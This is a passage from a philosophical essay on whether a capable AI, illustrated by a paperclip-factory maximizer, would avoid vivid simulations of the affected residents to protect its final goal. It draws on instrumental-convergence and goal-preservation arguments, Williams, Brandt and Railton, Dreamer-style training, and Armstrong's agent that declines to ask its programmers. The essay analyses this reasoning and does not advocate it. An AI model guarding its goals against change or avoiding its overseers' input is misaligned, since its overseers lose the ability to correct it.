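| Total value by the fixed standard | 10 | 0 | She should press |
| Total value by the shifting standard | 10 | 12 | She should not press |
| Times she fails to pursue a goal she then has | 0 | 0 | Either is allowed |

Some critics take Southan, Ward and Semler to be describing an agent with a shifting standard, and object that such an agent would swap its goal for a very easy one as soon as it could. Southan answers that the argument is not about such agents, and that giving up a goal need not satisfy anything, since the point is only that it leaves nothing dissatisfied. The table supports him, because if the novel scored 8 instead of 12, the shifting standard would require Marian to press the button, so an agent that uses it is not generally free to choose either way.

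Counting failures comes closer to their view, but it gives an agent very little guidance on how to act. If avoiding failure were all that mattered, an agent would have no reason to want anything, because it could avoid all future failures by giving up all its goals. Counting failures may be a fair minimum test of whether an agent is irrational, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do.

Other critics suspect that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can choose between two actions that each make 10 paperclips now, but one would also make it want cakes instead. If it counts only the paperclips it makes now, it has no preference between them. If it plans even one step further and still judges the result by paperclips, it will refuse the change, unless it would do the same thing at the next step anyway. Southan replies that short-sightedness is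 irrelevant and that the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. He defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. One of his critics thinks a goal must also work like a desire and move the agent to prevent whatever would defeat it, including the loss of the goal.

Both sides have a point. A person unmoved by any threat to her goal would hardly have that goal. But two agents could both want a blue wall and work equally hard at painting it, while only one cared what happened to the wall after its own preference changed. An agent can want a blue wall, and be good at getting what it wants, without using its current goal to judge what happens after that goal changes.

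### How often keeping a desire is the best choice

Gallow assumes the fixed standard and asks how often an agent that uses it would choose to keep its desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Her desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out, and he treats these numbers as random draws. No outcome is likely to please her more than any other, and knowing how much she likes one outcome does not help predict how much she likes the rest. So if Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, however impressive one of them looks to a human observer.

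A change of desires is different because it affects what Sia will choose later. In Gallow's example, she can keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or she can adopt new desires that will lead her to choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. Then she never does better by changing her desires. Half the time she prefers *a*, and the change makes no difference. The other half of the time she prefers *b*, and she does better to keep her desires.

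Sia might also care whether her desires change. For instance, she might like getting *a* as a changed agent. Changing still leads to only one outcome, while keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, and she keeps her desires two times in three. With ten prizes instead of two, she would keep them ten times in eleven.

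He also describes a case in which keeping a goal would defeat it. Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left one again. If she starts with the left button, she will press it five times in ten presses, and each press will change her goal. If she presses neither button, she will keep her goal but get nothing she wants. So even an agent with a fixed standard may choose an action that it predicts will change its goal. This contradicts a common argument, set out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, that an agent intent only on maximizing its utility function will never take an action that it predicts will alter that function.

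Another of Gallow's results may count against vivid simulation. If the random values follow a normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results she can predict. The value of an unpredictable act is an average over many outcomes, some good and some bad, so it is rarely the highest. He remarks that improving her own thinking may leave more to chance, because she won't know what she will choose afterwards. A simulation that might change her goals in ways she cannot foresee could also leave more to chance.

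Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that most agents will pursue. But he doesn't estimate how often agents would face decisions like these, and he doubts that the bias would always outweigh other considerations. His results also don't resolve the timing problem. Sia tends to keep her desires because she judges the future by the desires she has now, and Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires her to judge it that way.

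### Whether running the simulation would be a mistake

In the factory example, an open simulation with a 20% chance of changing the paperclip system's goal lowers the expected number of paperclips, so starting it is a mistake by the fixed standard. With a 5% chance, the simulation raises the expected number, so starting it is not a mistake by that standard, even if the goal then changes. On Southan, Ward and Semler's view, the system makes no mistake in either case, and would make none even if the goal were certain to change.

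The system is more like Marian than Ronya. It starts the simulation to make more paperclips and still wants them while the simulation loads, so it doesn't decide to drop its goal. Southan says that the paper is about intentional changes of goal, not accidental ones, and a side effect that the agent foresees but doesn't aim at falls somewhere between the two. If the timing argument works, it should also cover such side effects, since it requires only that the goal is gone by the time the losses occur. But the system can't use Ronya's defense that she had already dropped her goal when she declined the means to it.

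It is harder to show that the system is irrational than that Marian is, though, because Broome's requirement concerns means that the agent believes to be necessary. Marian's wall will certainly stay half painted if she loses her goal, but the paperclip system expects to make 20 million paperclips even if its goal changes, and the goal may well survive. Keeping the goal is therefore not necessary for making paperclips, or even for making a lot of them. A critic would have to object instead that the system chose an option with a lower expected value, and this objection depends on scoring the future by a fixed standard. Someone who is convinced that Marian is irrational could still doubt that running a risky simulation is irrational.

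### If avoidance is useful but not required

Southan grants that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational. He denies only that instrumental rationality requires it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making the goal more likely to come about, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually promotes it.

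Much of the prediction survives this concession. People often do useful things that they could skip without being irrational, and a forecast of what an agent will do doesn't have to show that doing otherwise would be irrational. If an outsider offered to rewrite the paperclip system's goal and gave it nothing in return, the system could protect its goal by declining and would lose nothing, so one would expect it to decline.

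A system that avoids a vivid simulation gives up a better forecast. An agent with a fixed standard can use the calculation in the factory example to decide whether to avoid the simulation. An agent without a fixed standard could make the same calculation, see that the simulation would probably mean fewer paperclips, and run it anyway because it wants the forecast now. It could do this without any failure of intelligence or instrumental rationality.

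Whether a real AI would avoid the simulation therefore depends on how its makers built or trained it. One of Southan's critics thinks that AI systems are likely to use something like a fixed standard, because people roughly do, current systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but adds that the argument applies to fewer kinds of mind than Bostrom or Omohundro wanted, since they hoped to predict the behavior of minds quite unlike any that exist. The narrower argument may be enough for an AI trained on human writing to do human work, but evidence about such systems could overturn it, and high capability alone would not make an AI guard its goals.

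## The view that vivid imagining is part of good deliberation

Several philosophers, most influentially Bernard Williams, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, hold that an agent deliberates well only if it vividly imagines what its options involve. They were writing about what people have reason to do and what is good for them, not about AI. But on their views, a system that refused to simulate the residents might be keeping its goal only by reasoning badly.

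### Imagination and reasons

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, ranks Williams's "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) among the most influential papers in ethics since it appeared. Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the decision to do it by a "sound deliberative route" from the motives he already has, which Williams called his subjective motivational set. The set contains ordinary desires as well as loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction.

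One of Williams's examples is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink the petrol with tonic, because his wish for a gin and tonic would not lead him to do so if he knew the truth. Sound deliberation therefore starts from true beliefs. As Finlay summarizes Williams, it must also be valid and fully imaginative. A woman who longs to retire to a remote farmhouse might lose the desire once she pictures February there in detail, and picturing a small town instead might give her a desire she has never had. Williams thought that imagination can both remove and create desires, and that deliberation is working properly when this happens. So a person can have a reason to do something and fail to see it only because she has not imagined enough.

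On Williams's view, some ways of acquiring a motive do not give an agent a reason to act. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) imagines an agent who has no interest in counting blades of grass and would gain one only through radical brain surgery. The possibility of surgery gives her no reason to count them. For the paperclip system, the question is whether vividly simulating the residents is more like picturing February or more like surgery.

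The answer depends on what belongs in the motivational set. Finlay describes a narrow reading of Williams, on which the set contains only desires and similar states, and a wide reading, on which it also contains mere dispositions to be moved. Suppose the system wants only paperclips, but would come to care about the man with asthma if it simulated him accurately. On the wide reading, it already has a disposition that could lead it to decide to help him, so it may have a reason to help him now. On the narrow reading, the simulation would give it a new goal, and before then it has a reason to help him only if doing so would lead to more paperclips.

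The wide reading counts too many changes as goal discovery. If an accurate simulation can change an agent's goals, the agent was already disposed to change in that way. If that disposition were enough for the agent to have had the new goal all along, no accurate simulation could ever alter a goal. Distinguishing discovery from alteration therefore requires the narrow reading or something close to it.

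Some of Williams's critics would go further than either reading. Finlay reports that John McDowell suggests a person might need something like a conversion to become responsive to their reasons, and that Elijah Millgram suggests they might need certain experiences. If they are right, the paperclip system may already have had a reason to help the residents, but might recognize it only through a change in its final goal. Bostrom could accept this, because a system could be intelligent in his sense without noticing such reasons.

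Even on Williams's own view, good deliberation may not lead to a single conclusion. According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, he thought that imagination rather than a set of rules guides deliberation, and that what an agent has reason to do is therefore partly indeterminate. Two equally careful simulations of the town might leave the system with conflicting goals, and it could not treat both as discoveries of what it had wanted all along.

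### Exposing desires to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls to mind information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. He suggested that moral philosophers could replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" and lose nothing important.

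In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett explains that Brandt took the idea from real therapies but kept only the parts that work through facts and logic. Brandt left out the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially produced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in someone else's values.

The test applies to intrinsic desires, which correspond to final goals and are defined as those that persist when a person puts the likely consequences out of mind. For example, suppose a man who grew up poor now wants money for its own sake. He repeatedly pictures the savings he already has, the things he goes without to add to them, and the cousin he dislikes who will inherit everything. Brandt considers the man's desire for money irrational if it would fade under this treatment, and otherwise has no further objection to it.

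By Brandt's definition, an agent's reason for avoiding vivid simulation can be evidence that its goal is irrational. Suppose the paperclip system refuses to simulate the residents because it predicts that it would lose its goal after repeated, vivid and accurate exposure to information about what its factories do to people. If that prediction is correct and the information is relevant, the goal is irrational. The case that the system is protecting an irrational goal therefore gets stronger as its evidence for the prediction improves.

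How much this matters depends on whether Brandt's treatment corrects desires or only changes them. Sennett points to a compulsive eater who knows the dangers well, and to an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends. If no amount of vivid thinking would weaken their desires, Brandt has to call those desires rational. Brandt accepted that desires learned very firmly in early life could pass his test for this reason. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake and suggests a third category, non-rational desires, for desires the treatment doesn't affect. A paperclip maximizer whose goal no simulation could change would also pass Brandt's test, but only because its goal resists change, as the alcoholic's desire does.

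The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a related objection in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, where she argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. His treatment loosens associations that people formed by accident in childhood, so it may separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but that doesn't separate rational desires from irrational ones. Brandt's emphasis on repetition supports her objection. The man may learn something the first time he pictures his savings, but he probably learns nothing the fortieth time. If his desire changes only then, new information probably didn't change it.

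Brandt's best reply is that people can know a fact without taking it in. A smoker may recite the mortality figures for years before they affect her, and people's attention is limited, so repetition may be how they come to give a fact its due weight. This is plausible for people, but less so for a system that can store a fact after one exposure and consult it in every later decision. If such a system needed 40 vivid simulations before it began to care about the residents, the simulations would more likely have conditioned it than helped it take in a fact.

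### The informed adviser

Railton's 1986 account relies on an imaginary adviser. In his main example, which *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and wants to drink milk. His adviser is a fully rational and fully informed version of himself, who would know that clear liquids would help him and milk would not. This idealized Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, and on Railton's account that is what makes them good for him. Railton required the adviser's knowledge to be vivid as well as complete, so that the adviser would appreciate what each option would be like.

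The adviser chooses for the actual Lonnie, not for himself, and this matters because the two may need different things. A lost traveler, for example, needs a map. If she knew everything about the city, she would not want a map for herself, but she would want her lost self to have one, and this second preference gives the right answer about what she needs. Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even leading critics of such accounts regard this feature as an improvement.

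Railton's account does not tell anyone to imagine everything vividly. The adviser has done so, but may not want the actual person to. For example, a nervous speaker's adviser has pictured in detail every way the speech could go wrong, but would probably want him to picture none of them before he goes on stage. So an agent that avoids a vivid simulation could be doing what its adviser would recommend.

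The advice the paperclip system would get depends on what its adviser would want after running all the simulations. If the adviser still wanted only paperclips, it would tell the actual system to avoid any simulation that was likely to change its goal for little gain. If the adviser had come to care about the residents, it would probably want the actual system to care about them too, and might recommend the simulation for that purpose. The actual system cannot tell which kind of adviser it has from its own current wants.

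### Whether vividness gives a desire authority

Allan Gibbard raised doubts about theories of this kind in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). As his cases are usually retold, an official stays honest because he never lets himself picture the house and holidays that bribes would buy. If he pictured them vividly enough, he would start taking money. A man enjoying his meal at a dinner party would lose his appetite if he pictured what was going on in everyone's stomach. Neither man lacks information, since the official knows what money can buy and the diner knows about digestion. Each seems better off not dwelling on what he knows, and it is hard to see what mistake dwelling on it would correct.

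A defender of Brandt can reply that the official has pictured only one side, and that he should picture just as vividly his own trial and the applicant who loses her license because she cannot pay. This may well keep him honest. But then his honesty is rational only if the thought of the applicant happens to move him more than the thought of the house, which seems to be a fact about his psychology and not about whether he should take the money.

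Railton's account handles the diner more easily. An adviser who had lost his appetite would still know that the actual diner was enjoying himself, and would probably want him to carry on. The official is a harder case, because an adviser who had come to love money might want the actual official to take the bribes. Railton could accept that bribes might be good for the official and still hold that taking them is wrong, since his account of a person's good is not an account of right and wrong.

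The philosopher David Enoch doubts that there is a good reason to defer to informed desires if desires are what make things good for people. In his example, someone who wants to know the time has a reason to keep her watch in good repair, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, she would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why she should improve them before consulting them.

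Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information and experience give a person a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating it, because she would love it. Similarly, people who run ice cream tastings have tasters cleanse their palates between flavors to judge each one more accurately, and they can do this without any view about which flavor should win.

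This rationale explains why the diner can ignore his stomach, because picturing digestion does not show him what the dinner would be like for him and makes the dinner worse. The implications for the paperclip system are less clear. If it wants to build a factory beside the town without grasping what this would be like for the man with asthma, it seems to want something it does not fully understand. But the system could answer that it wants the factory only for the paperclips, which it fully understands.

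David Velleman raised a different problem in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good". One can represent the same fact in many ways, and each may affect desires differently. The system could represent the man's asthma as a lung-function reading, the sound of his breathing at night, an animation of a narrowing airway or a page of his diary. All four could be accurate, and any of them could be vivid in some respect, since detail, clarity and emotional intensity do not always go together. If the diary made the system care about him and the animation did not, telling the system to represent the fact in an ideally vivid way would not settle what the system should want.

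Don Loeb's 1995 article on full-information theories of individual good raises a similar worry about how a person receives information. An agent that learns first about the man's asthma and then about the 600 jobs at the factory may end up with different desires from one that learns the same facts in the opposite order. Defenders of ideal vividness could choose the representation or order that produces the most sensible desires, but they would need a prior view of which desires are sensible. Fumagalli quotes a similar criticism from the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative".

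Perhaps the best reply is to give authority only to desires that stay the same across many accurate representations. If the system came to care about the man whether it heard his breathing, read his diary or watched the animation, and in whatever order, the cause would more plausibly be the facts about him than the way it encountered them. This requirement would also rule out most adversarial inputs, which tend to depend on one particular wording or image. But many desires might shift from one representation to another, and the theory would then imply little about what the agent should want. Agreement among the representations also doesn't show that the system cared about the man beforehand, because the diary, the breathing and the animation might all give it the same new goal.

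### Whether the informed self speaks for the actual one

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that even if there were one best way to represent every fact, the person who had taken them all in might be a stranger to the person who asked for advice. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes a person who freely points out friends' faults and lacks the empathy to notice how much this hurts them. His adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, and so may care about the friends' feelings in a way that he does not. If he asks why he should do what this more sensitive person wants, it is hard to give him an answer he would accept. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself would want it.

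The paperclip system is in much the same position as the blunt friend. Its adviser may need something like sympathy to know what it is like for the man to lie awake, and a system with sympathy is no longer a reliable guide to the goals of a system without it. Loeb made a similar point about people in general. In a passage Fumagalli quotes, he says that a person's fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motives should bear on the person's good.

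Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that becoming fully informed would change a person for the better. He also argues that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of their motivation, so an informed self can take them into account. If the blunt man has sometimes wished he were kinder, his adviser's sympathy helps him become what he wants to be. This seems right for him, but the paperclip system has no such wish, and gaining sympathy would be a loss judged by its present goal. Beaulieu's reply works best for agents that already have some reason of their own to welcome the change.

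Rosati proposed a requirement that fits this pattern. According to Sobel (2001), she held that what someone would want under certain ideal conditions bears on her good only if she would now care that she would want it, while thinking as clearly as she ordinarily can. She need not already want the thing. A student choosing between medicine and music may not yet want to be a doctor, but if she learned that she would want to be one after seeing a hospital from the inside, she would probably take this seriously. If the paperclip system learned that it would want to help the residents after simulating them, it would treat this only as a warning.

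Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser could exist. To compare a life of close attention to other people with a life of determined indifference to them, an adviser would have to appreciate both from the inside. Appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of character, and an adviser who could switch between the two characters might have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

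David Sobel raised a similar difficulty in 1994, which Gwern outlines in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser only hears about a life, it may miss something that only experience reveals. If it lives many lives in sequence and remembers them, the memories may distort the later ones. For example, it could not experience the life of a contented villager who knows of no other way to live, because it would already know of hundreds. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it can avoid this distortion, but when its memories return it may have hundreds of conflicting verdicts and no obvious way to combine them.

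Gwern's main reply is that the objection requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that no way of making moral decisions could meet. Gwern also reports a reply from Stephen Campbell, who thinks a rough ranking of lives is good enough, since people cannot rank ice cream flavors perfectly either. In another reply Gwern reports, Anton Tupa argues that the adviser does not need to adopt the viewpoint of each life, because he has trouble seeing how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. Tupa defends the adviser by giving up the claim that vivid imagining is necessary. If he is right, the paperclip system could know everything it needs to about the man with asthma without simulating his experience, and would not be deliberating badly if it refused to simulate it.

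Fumagalli's defense relies on informed preferences rather than a perfect adviser. He distinguishes people's actual preferences from the *informed* preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgment, and from the *ideal* preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He thinks the usual objections succeed against theories based on actual or ideal preferences but not against theories based on informed ones. On an informed-preference theory, satisfying a preference can make a person better off even if her information is incomplete and her preferences are not fully consistent. How much information she needs can vary with the person and the choice. Norlin had similarly pointed out in 1995 that Rosati's arguments do not count against views that require a person to know only as much as she can know.

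This seems to be the most defensible form of the view as an account of human welfare, but it gives less support to the claim that refusing to imagine is always bad deliberation. If accurate information and careful judgment are enough, an agent that has read the medical records of everyone in the town might count as informed without vividly simulating any of the residents.

Zhuang raises a different objection to Railton's account, using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and listens to boring news on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that the informed David would want the actual David to go. If we must already know that music is good for David, Zhuang argues, the account is circular. If we can tell from David's present love of music, then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind,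 which Railton wanted to avoid. And if only the informed David loves music, the actual David may feel nothing about it and so have no reason to go.

The charge of circularity is the weakest part of this argument because, as Zhuang grants, Railton might reply that something can be good for David even if nobody can know it. The last part is stronger, but it depends on why David feels nothing. If he has never heard live music and would love it, most people would say he is missing something. But if he has heard plenty and would love it only after becoming informed had changed his tastes, it is hard to see why the actual David should go.

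### Having a reason and acting on it

Even if the defenders of vivid imagining are right, and the paperclip system has a reason to care about the residents that it would recognize if it imagined them well, it might not imagine them. These theories are about what an agent has reason to want, or what is good for it, while the avoidance argument is a prediction about what the agent will do, so both could be correct about the same system.

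On Finlay's interpretation of Williams, to believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. The residents' suffering could explain why the system would fit filters if it imagined them fully. But the avoidance argument is about a system that is still deciding whether to deliberate in that way. If the argument is right, the system avoids the simulation because running it would lead the system to help the residents.

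Williams held that every rational agent has a general interest in being correctly informed, and he used this to explain why sound deliberation includes correcting factual mistakes but not adding moral motives. Sobel (2001) points out that Williams gives no argument for this interest, although he demands one from anyone who claims that all rational agents care about morality. Even if all agents had the interest, it would only give them a reason to become informed. Sobel notes that if every rational agent wanted to look at great works of art, looking at them would still not be part of sound deliberation.

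This view helps even less to predict whether an AI would avoid such simulation, because the paperclip system's interest in protecting its goal will sometimes be stronger than its interest in being informed.

A defender of vivid imagining might answer that a system which deliberates badly cannot be very capable. That would matter a great deal if true, because the avoidance argument is about capable agents. But Williams or Brandt would fault the system only for leaving one source of motives unexplored and perhaps keeping a goal that would not survive a fair test. Neither failing prevents it from choosing a good site, designing efficient machines or predicting the price of steel. It does predict the town's reaction less accurately, and if it avoids many simulations, such losses might add up.

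The theories do predict the behavior of agents that already want to deliberate in this way. Sobel (2009) cites the philosopher David Lewis's observation that people who are unsure whether something is good for them often try to imagine it more fully, and assume that this improves their judgment. They do this because they don't treat their present desires as final. The avoidance argument rests on the agent treating its present goal as final, and is much less convincing for an agent that is unsure what its goal is.

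### When an agent would want to discover its goals

Suppose a factory's designers trained its AI without writing down a goal, and the AI is unsure whether it wants only paperclips or also wants the residents to be well. It must choose between a cheap factory and a clean one. If it wants only paperclips, the cheap factory scores 100 by its goal and the clean one 60. If it also wants the residents to be well, the cheap factory scores 30 and the clean one 100.

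A vivid simulation of the residents would show the AI whether it cares about them, but with one danger. If it does not care about them already, there is a chance *a* that the simulation will make it care. It will then build the clean factory and score only 60 by the goal it had. Let *r* be the chance that it cares already. While *r* is below 4/11, or about 36%, the AI would build the cheap factory if it had to guess. Its expected scores are:

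Without the simulation: 100 − 70*r*

With the simulation: 100 − 40*a*(1 − *r*)

The simulation is therefore worth running when *a* is below 1.75 × *r*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is above 4/11, the AI would build the clean factory if it had to guess. At worst, the simulation would then lead it to build the clean factory in every case, so the AI loses nothing by running it.

| Chance that the AI already cares about the residents | Expected score without the simulation | The simulation is worth running if the chance of alteration is below |
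|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Never worth running |
| 1% | 99.3 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 93 | 19% |
| 20% | 86 | 44% |
| 40% | 76 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation depends on comparing scores across two different goals, which is questionable. It also leaves out any improvement in the AI's forecasts. But it shows why an agent that doubts its own goals can have reason to seek vivid simulation rather than avoid it. An AI that is certain it wants only paperclips has nothing to learn about its goals, but one that sees even a 10% chance that it already cares about the residents should accept a fairly large risk of having its goals changed to find out.

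This agent also differs in that a longer future doesn't lower the risk of goal change it can accept. If it learns what it really wants, it can use that knowledge in all 10,000 decisions, so the gain from discovery grows along with the loss from a changed goal. In the factory example, a better forecast helped with only one decision, while a changed goal would spoil 10,000.

However, the AI may be unable to tell whether it has discovered a goal it already had or acquired a new one. Suppose *r* and *a* are both 10%. Out of 100 such AIs that run the simulation, 19 would find that they care about the residents. Ten of them would have cared all along, and the simulation would have changed the goals of the other nine. All 19 would have the same motives afterwards, and might be equally confident that they had discovered something about themselves.

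Checking a watch, as in Enoch's example, makes sense because the time is a fact independent of the reading. Discovering a goal likewise requires a fact about the goal that is independent of the agent's reaction to the simulation. The AI's earlier choices might provide such a fact. If it had chosen quieter machines at a time when no resident could have complained, even though this meant fewer paperclips, it probably already cared about the residents. If it had never given up a paperclip for anyone, sudden concern for the residents would look more like a change in its goals. The AI can also apply Rosati's requirement by asking, before the simulation, whether it would accept its reaction as evidence of what it wants. If it would treat any concern for the residents as damage, it is not really trying to discover its goals.

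Some agents may have no settled goal for a simulation to reveal. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* defends the view that an agent's motivational set can be indeterminate. Training might leave an AI disposed to favor the residents in some situations and ignore them in others, without giving it a settled goal. A vivid simulation might then give it a definite goal for the first time. Such an AI has less to lose by imagining the residents than a paperclip maximizer does, but it can't justify the simulation as a way of learning what it already wanted. It would have to want its goals settled and be willing to let the simulation settle them.

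## The view that simulation informs an AI without altering its goals

An AI with a settled goal might run the most vivid simulation available without its goal changing. The paperclip system would then have no need to avoid simulation to protect its goal. It could simulate every breath the man with asthma takes, learn that he will join a blockade in March, and use that prediction to make more paperclips.

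### The Humean argument

The argument for this view starts from Hume's claim that beliefs alone never produce a desire. By learning about the residents, the system can find out which actions lead to paperclips and so gain new instrumental desires, such as a desire to fit filters. But a new final desire would have to come from a desire the system already has, and its only final desire is for paperclips. A vivid simulation contains far more detail than a table of complaints, but on this view the detail is just more information.

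Häggström imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. The AI works out that killing all humans would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. It accepts that this is true, but its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what", because it cares about winning at Go.

Hume's view of people is less helpful to the argument. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he held that sympathy works by making the idea of another person's feeling so vivid that it becomes that feeling. A vivid idea could then produce a feeling in people that belief alone could not. Whether vividness could have a similar effect in an AI depends on whether something in the AI turns vivid representations into motives.

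### A paperclip maximizer that reflects on its goal

Häggström was replying to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argued in 2021 that a superintelligent AI would be excellent at ethical reasoning and so would realize paperclips are not worth killing for. They thought anyone who denied this had to say that the AI could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones.

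Häggström rejects the idea that the AI could not reflect, because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything humans can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal. When it did, it would still judge the alternatives by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would almost always keep its current goal.

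The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system could not look beyond this narrow standard and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a system that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier. By the same reasoning, a system that came to care about the residents after simulating them would always have had a more complicated goal, such as making paperclips until it vividly pictured someone the paperclips harmed.

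This answer makes the view true by definition, and it doesn't help an observer determine which real systems have the simple goal and which have the complicated one. Häggström admits that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. He thinks they might not be if three disputed claims about morality were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. Vivid simulation might help an agent learn these truths. But if a system learned from a simulation that the man's suffering was objectively bad, this would lead it to help him only if the third claim were also true.

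Häggström suggests that people change their goals more easily because they lack a clear view of their final goals. They try out different goals until one seems to fit, and other people can influence them fairly easily. His account therefore applies best to an AI that has one definite goal and knows what it is. How well it applies to other systems depends on where the goal is located and whether a simulation can affect it.

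### A planner with a fixed utility function

The simplest system that fits the account has separate parts for predicting and for valuing. One part predicts what would happen under each plan, partly by simulating the residents. A utility function then scores each predicted outcome, and a search procedure picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose the system expects residents to block the road in a year. It scores a plan without filters at 110 million paperclips and a plan with filters at 104 million, because filters cost money but prevent the blockade. The system then simulates the residents and learns that they would block the road within a month. This lowers the score of the plan without filters to 90 million, so the system fits filters. It has changed its behavior in the residents' favor, but its utility function has not changed.

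However vivid the simulation is, it can change only the system's predictions and therefore its choice of plan, because nothing in the procedure rewrites the utility function. A software fault could still let the simulation overwrite that function, and if the function is a trained network, it might give a strange enough scene a wildly wrong score. But understanding what the man's life is like would not by itself cause either failure.

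This design fits the Humean argument almost perfectly, but it is quite unlike today's most capable AI systems, which are language models with no separate utility function.

### An agent trained on imagined episodes

Some AI systems learn to act by practicing in an imagined world. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced one called Dreamer. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reported that a later version, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recorded play. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

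Dreamer 4 first learns from videos to predict what will happen after each action. It then uses recorded play to learn a policy, which chooses actions, and a reward model, which scores situations. In the last phase, it trains on simulated play. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, Dreamer 4 predicts the result, the reward model scores it, and the cycle repeats. Training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

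During this phase, Hafner and colleagues update only the policy and a component that predicts future reward, and freeze the rest of the network. Imagining therefore changes what the agent does but not how the reward model scores it. Suppose an agent like this practiced running the factory, with a reward model that counted only paperclips. Even if it imagined ten thousand of the man's bad nights, they would affect its policy only through lost paperclip production.

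But a learned reward model can be wrong. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Training in Imagination* that random errors in the rewards average out over many imagined episodes, while a systematic bias can keep pushing the policy in the wrong direction no matter how many there are. For example, if the most productive factories in the recordings happened to be in cheerful towns, the reward model might learn to reward smiling residents. The policy would then learn to make people smile, even if that meant making fewer paperclips. The agent's apparent kindness would come from an error the reward model learned from the recordings, before the agent imagined any residents.

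Whether imagining changes this agent's goal depends on which part counts as the goal. Imagining does not change what the reward model scores, but it does, by design, change what the finished policy tends to bring about. The agent cannot avoid the simulation in either case, because the training program controls when it happens and the policy only chooses actions within it.

The reward model is also safe only because the designers froze it. Hafner and colleagues note that updating the whole network works slightly better, but that they must then keep training it on its earlier tasks, including predicting rewards, so that it doesn't lose those abilities. Without this continued training, practicing in imagination could damage the part of the agent used to judge what is worth doing.

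### An agent that learns its values from evidence

Designers might instead want an AI to learn what to value. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) models an agent that assigns each possible utility function a probability of being correct and updates these probabilities on new evidence. If its designers counted the agent's reaction to a simulation as evidence, simulating the residents could change its values in the same way as its beliefs. Hume could accept this because the agent is built from the start to pursue whichever utility function turns out to be correct, but information could then redirect everything it does.

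In Armstrong's example, taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should value cakes and a 50% chance that it should value deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because their expected value is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the cake.

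| The agent's situation | Expected score if it asks | Expected score if it doesn't ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer is equally likely, and it judges its later acts by its present values | 1 | 1.5 | Don't ask |
| Either answer is equally likely, and it judges its later acts by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 | Ask |
| It knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 | Don't ask |
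| It knows the answer will be "cake", but it can bake three cakes or cause one death | 3 | 1.5 | Ask |

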